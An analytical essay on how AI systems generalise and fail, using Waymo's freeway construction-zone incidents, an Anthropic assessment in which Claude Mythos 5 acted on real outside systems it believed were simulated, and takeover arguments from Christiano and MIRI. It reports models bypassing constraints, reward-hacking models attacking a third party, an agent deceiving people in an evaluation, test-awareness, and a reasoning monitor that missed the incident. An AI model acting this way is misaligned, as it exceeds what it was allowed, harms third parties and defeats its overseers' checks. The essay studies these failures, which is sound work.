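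One of Firestone's examples shows that "ability" needs a more exact meaning. Many networks classify by texture, so they call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the answer, the networks used shape instead. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, and did not because their training never demanded it. But the new training produced different weights, so the result shows that such networks can learn to use shape, not that the original ones already could. Retraining the Pong agent against a stationary opponent would likewise reveal little about what it could do before. OpenAI's harness change, however, left GPT-5.6 Sol's weights alone, so the higher score does show an ability the model already had.

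The human standard can also be too high. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other creatures and machines against an inflated idea of human competence. People's scores fell in the altered Ms. Pac-Man maze, but that doesn't show that they had never been able to play.

### "It is brittle, so it can't do much harm"

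Biedenkapp (2026) writes in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* that trained policies often fail outside the range of their training, which limits their impact in the real world. Biedenkapp means their usefulness, but the reassuring argument extends the point to harm: AI systems can't do much harm, because they do badly in unfamiliar conditions and serious harm requires doing well in them.

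The premise about harm is plausible for a plan that people would resist, but not for accidents. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco on 5 November 2026. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways six days later. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, along with a car that tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the closure and no car hit anything. But a car can endanger road workers by continuing to drive competently where it should have stopped.

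There had also been similar incidents before the one in November. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists six events in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents and a recall of about 4,000 vehicles. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May to solve the problem and began to resume them in late July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

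The cars therefore failed again after an attempted repair. Perhaps the repair covered particular kinds of closure but not what they had in common, as happened with KataGo's extra training on its weak positions. If so, more varied examples would help. Or perhaps the repair should have covered this closure but did not work, in which case better testing of it would help.

The other premise, that AI systems do badly in unfamiliar conditions, is too general. Waymo's own analyses have found that, mile for mile, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is compatible with a serious weakness in rare conditions. Let $q$ be the share of miles driven near freeway closures, and let $R_1$ and $R_0$ be the cars' injury-crash rates there and elsewhere, each as a multiple of the human rate. If people crash about equally often per mile in both, the overall rate is

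$$R=(1-q)R_0+qR_1 .$$

A good average can't rule out a local failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in a thousand is near a closure, and that the cars have ten times the human rate of injury crashes there but a fifth of it elsewhere. Their overall rate would then be 0.21 times the human rate, or 79 per cent below it. The construction incidents do not show that the cars are more dangerous than people, or even that they usually fail at closures, because a count of failures leaves out the closures that the cars avoided.

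Brittleness can even make harm more likely. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake in the same place, as the three taxis near San Francisco did. Anyone who wants a system to fail can also search for the conditions that make it fail, as KataGo's opponents did.

### "It adapts, so it will be reliable"

Biedenkapp hopes that agents which take account of their circumstances "can be deployed safely and efficiently in the real world". This is a research aim, not a claim that adaptation guarantees safety. Biedenkapp also wants agents to consider laws and their own uncertainty as well as physics. To conclude that an adaptive agent is reliable, we must assume that it uses its skill for the intended goal, which goal misgeneralisation shows can be false. We must also assume that it will revise any belief the evidence contradicts, including one it needs to continue its task.

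An agent can change its methods while keeping a mistaken belief about its situation, as happened in a set of cybersecurity tests. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during these tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they acted on real outside systems. Most of the assessment concerns Claude Mythos 5, which took 1,881 actions and kept finding new approaches when one failed, but generally kept describing its surroundings as simulated.

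Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time and without the earlier history. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had followed only about 1 per cent of its actions with a clear statement that the system was real. It was therefore able to recognise the evidence but did not use that ability.

The contrast between 79 and 1 per cent somewhat overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the 1 per cent figure covers remarks the model made unprompted. The copies also lacked the history in which the instructions had described a simulation, and a reasonable agent gives some weight to its instructions. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of reality is twice as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. Seven independent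 signs then multiply the odds for reality by 128, which makes reality more likely than a simulation. So a strong initial belief can justify some delay in revising it, but not a delay of hundreds of actions.

An agent that believes it is in a simulation can avoid revising that belief indefinitely by supposing that the simulation can produce every sign of reality. Each sign is then equally likely whether or not the agent is in a simulation, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 whatever the agent observes. Mythos 5 reasoned much like this when it took real websites as proof of a very elaborate simulation. Its position was like that of the two-coin predictor, which grew more certain of a nonexistent bias in the coin as it saw more evidence.

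Other results are harder to explain as reasonable trust in the instructions. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, although the model had seen more evidence. The software also condensed the model's history twice. The figure fell to almost zero after the first time and rose to about 40 per cent after the second, so condensing the history did not reliably make the model drop its earlier conclusion.

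Changing the model's stated belief did not necessarily change what it did. At one point before the plan was under way, Anthropic edited the record to make the environment look more real and let the model continue from there. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still took actions outside the test in about 45 per cent of reruns, as it did without the edit. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of reruns.

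The model's own recent actions also seem to have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system the task had not named. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between.

These experiments do not settle what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic first said that the models acted as they did because they thought their targets were part of the simulation, but now says that it relied too heavily on the models' own statements. The reruns also started from a history the model had already built up, and other models graded many of the results. Still, a monitor for reckless behaviour that read the model's reasoning would probably have missed the incident. It flagged about 1 per cent of the actions with the reasoning included and about 50 per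 cent without it, so the mistaken belief, or the excuse, misled the monitor.

Other models did better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed that the test allowed it to proceed, and it became much less likely to do so when Anthropic added clues that nobody had given permission. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to predict what they would do in a real environment that they mistook for a test.

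### "It adapts and seeks high scores, so it may turn against people"

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the reasoning starts from the fact that training rewards systems for high scores instead of for helping people. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they argue that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, so the expected result of building it with present methods is human extinction.

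The argument has several steps:

1. Training rewards a high score, which is not always what people want.
2. The system comes to pursue scores, or some other unintended end, outside training as well.
3. Its skills carry over to a long conflict with people in the real world.
4. It meets a situation in which acting against people would serve its end and could succeed, and it does so.
5. People do not find out in time to stop it.

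The first step is well established, since raters can prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one. The other steps each depend on how something generalises.

The second step requires a tendency learned in graded tasks to persist in ungraded ones. Anthropic gives some evidence that such a tendency can spread. During Mythos 5's training, a classifier flagged about 2 to 3 per cent of episodes because the model had recognised a constraint and then found a reason to bypass it. In 42 per cent of those, the reason was that the tests would not check the constraint. Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged it to exploit flaws in the scoring. In a simulated task with no honest solution, this version attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did.

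The model did generalise from cheating on a test to harming a third party, though Anthropic had deliberately trained it to cheat and the simulation was simple. It was still pursuing its assigned task. In the four real incidents, too, Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt at concealment. In Christiano's main example, from a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent deceived people who stood in its way, but it did so to complete a challenge the evaluators had set. A takeover would need either a goal that outlasts any one task or a task that lasting control would help complete.

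The third step requires the most adaptation. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games faster than most people, but those games do not change between turns or adapt to counter the player. People who were losing control would change their defences, so the system would have to revise plans that had worked until then. Existing agents' failures are relevant only where they affect abilities the system would need in such a conflict. For example, a system that can't play Breakout when the colours change might still be excellent at persuading people or writing software.

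Christiano is also talking about systems far stronger than present ones. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. According to Patel's summary, he expects even a system trained entirely inside a data centre to be able to outcompete people. Such a system would have to extrapolate from simulated or digital tasks to the physical and political world. OpenAI's robot hand and *LocoFormer* make it more plausible that varied training can carry over from simulation, but their tasks were handling a cube and moving across a floor, with no opponent involved.

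The fourth step concerns situations that nobody can safely stage. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls them "dangerous inputs", contexts where a system could successfully go rogue. Developers have to infer what it would do there from its behaviour on safer inputs. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) answers the bleaker view by arguing that a system with alien motives can still follow instructions on the inputs that matter. If so, a system can generalise strangely in many ways without being dangerous, just as an agent can prefer unfamiliar purple objects and still fetch the coin. But this reply depends on good behaviour carrying over to the dangerous inputs, for which there is no direct evidence. Brown and Young's success in predicting their agents' preferences suggests that such inferences are possible in principle, though the evidence so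 far comes only from small mazes.

The fifth step holds if good behaviour under test does not carry over to use. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what the evaluator seems to want. Ofria's digital organisms did this without an elaborate plan, using only a cue and a fixed response. In the Anthropic incidents, by contrast, the models mistook the real world for a test. A system whose restraint depends on telling tests from real use can therefore do harm whether or not it identifies its situation correctly.

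Christiano puts the risk of a takeover within the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. If only a superintelligent system could take over, and the chance of one existing within the year is one in three, then the chance that it would take over is at least about three in ten ($0.10\div\tfrac13=0.3$). This is a minimum because the one-in-three figure assumes no slowdown, while the 10 per cent allows for one. Bensinger and colleagues consider disaster much more likely than that once superintelligence exists. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how goals and restraint generalise, and both estimates go well beyond what experiments have measured.

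### What a claim about failure should specify

"Driverless cars can't cope with roadworks" could mean that they swerve around cones on a city street or that they miss the sign on a closed ramp. To be checkable, a claim that an AI system fails, or will fail, should state four things:

- *The shift.* It should describe what changed and relative to what: the system's training, or its experience a moment earlier. For Waymo, this means closed freeway ramps and work zones, ideally with the number of closures that the cars handled correctly.
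- *The ability.* The system may lack an ability with its present weights, have it without using it, or be able to acquire it through training. These possibilities call for different remedies, and more training can make the second one worse if it rewards the wrong use.
- *The goal.* Observers should state what the system was pursuing when it failed, and what evidence separates that from the intended goal. If a description in terms of goals predicts nothing that a fixed response would not, they should say that too.
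- *The test set-up.* This includes the system's memory, tools and number of attempts, what its instructions had told it about its surroundings, and whether it could tell that it was in a test.

A forecast of takeover should meet the same standard. For example, one could look for a system trained on graded tasks that works against its operators even when no task or score gives it a reason to, and that finds a new way to do so after they change their defences. Incidents so far show some of these elements, but a model that stops when someone tells it plainly that its target is real lacks at least one of them.
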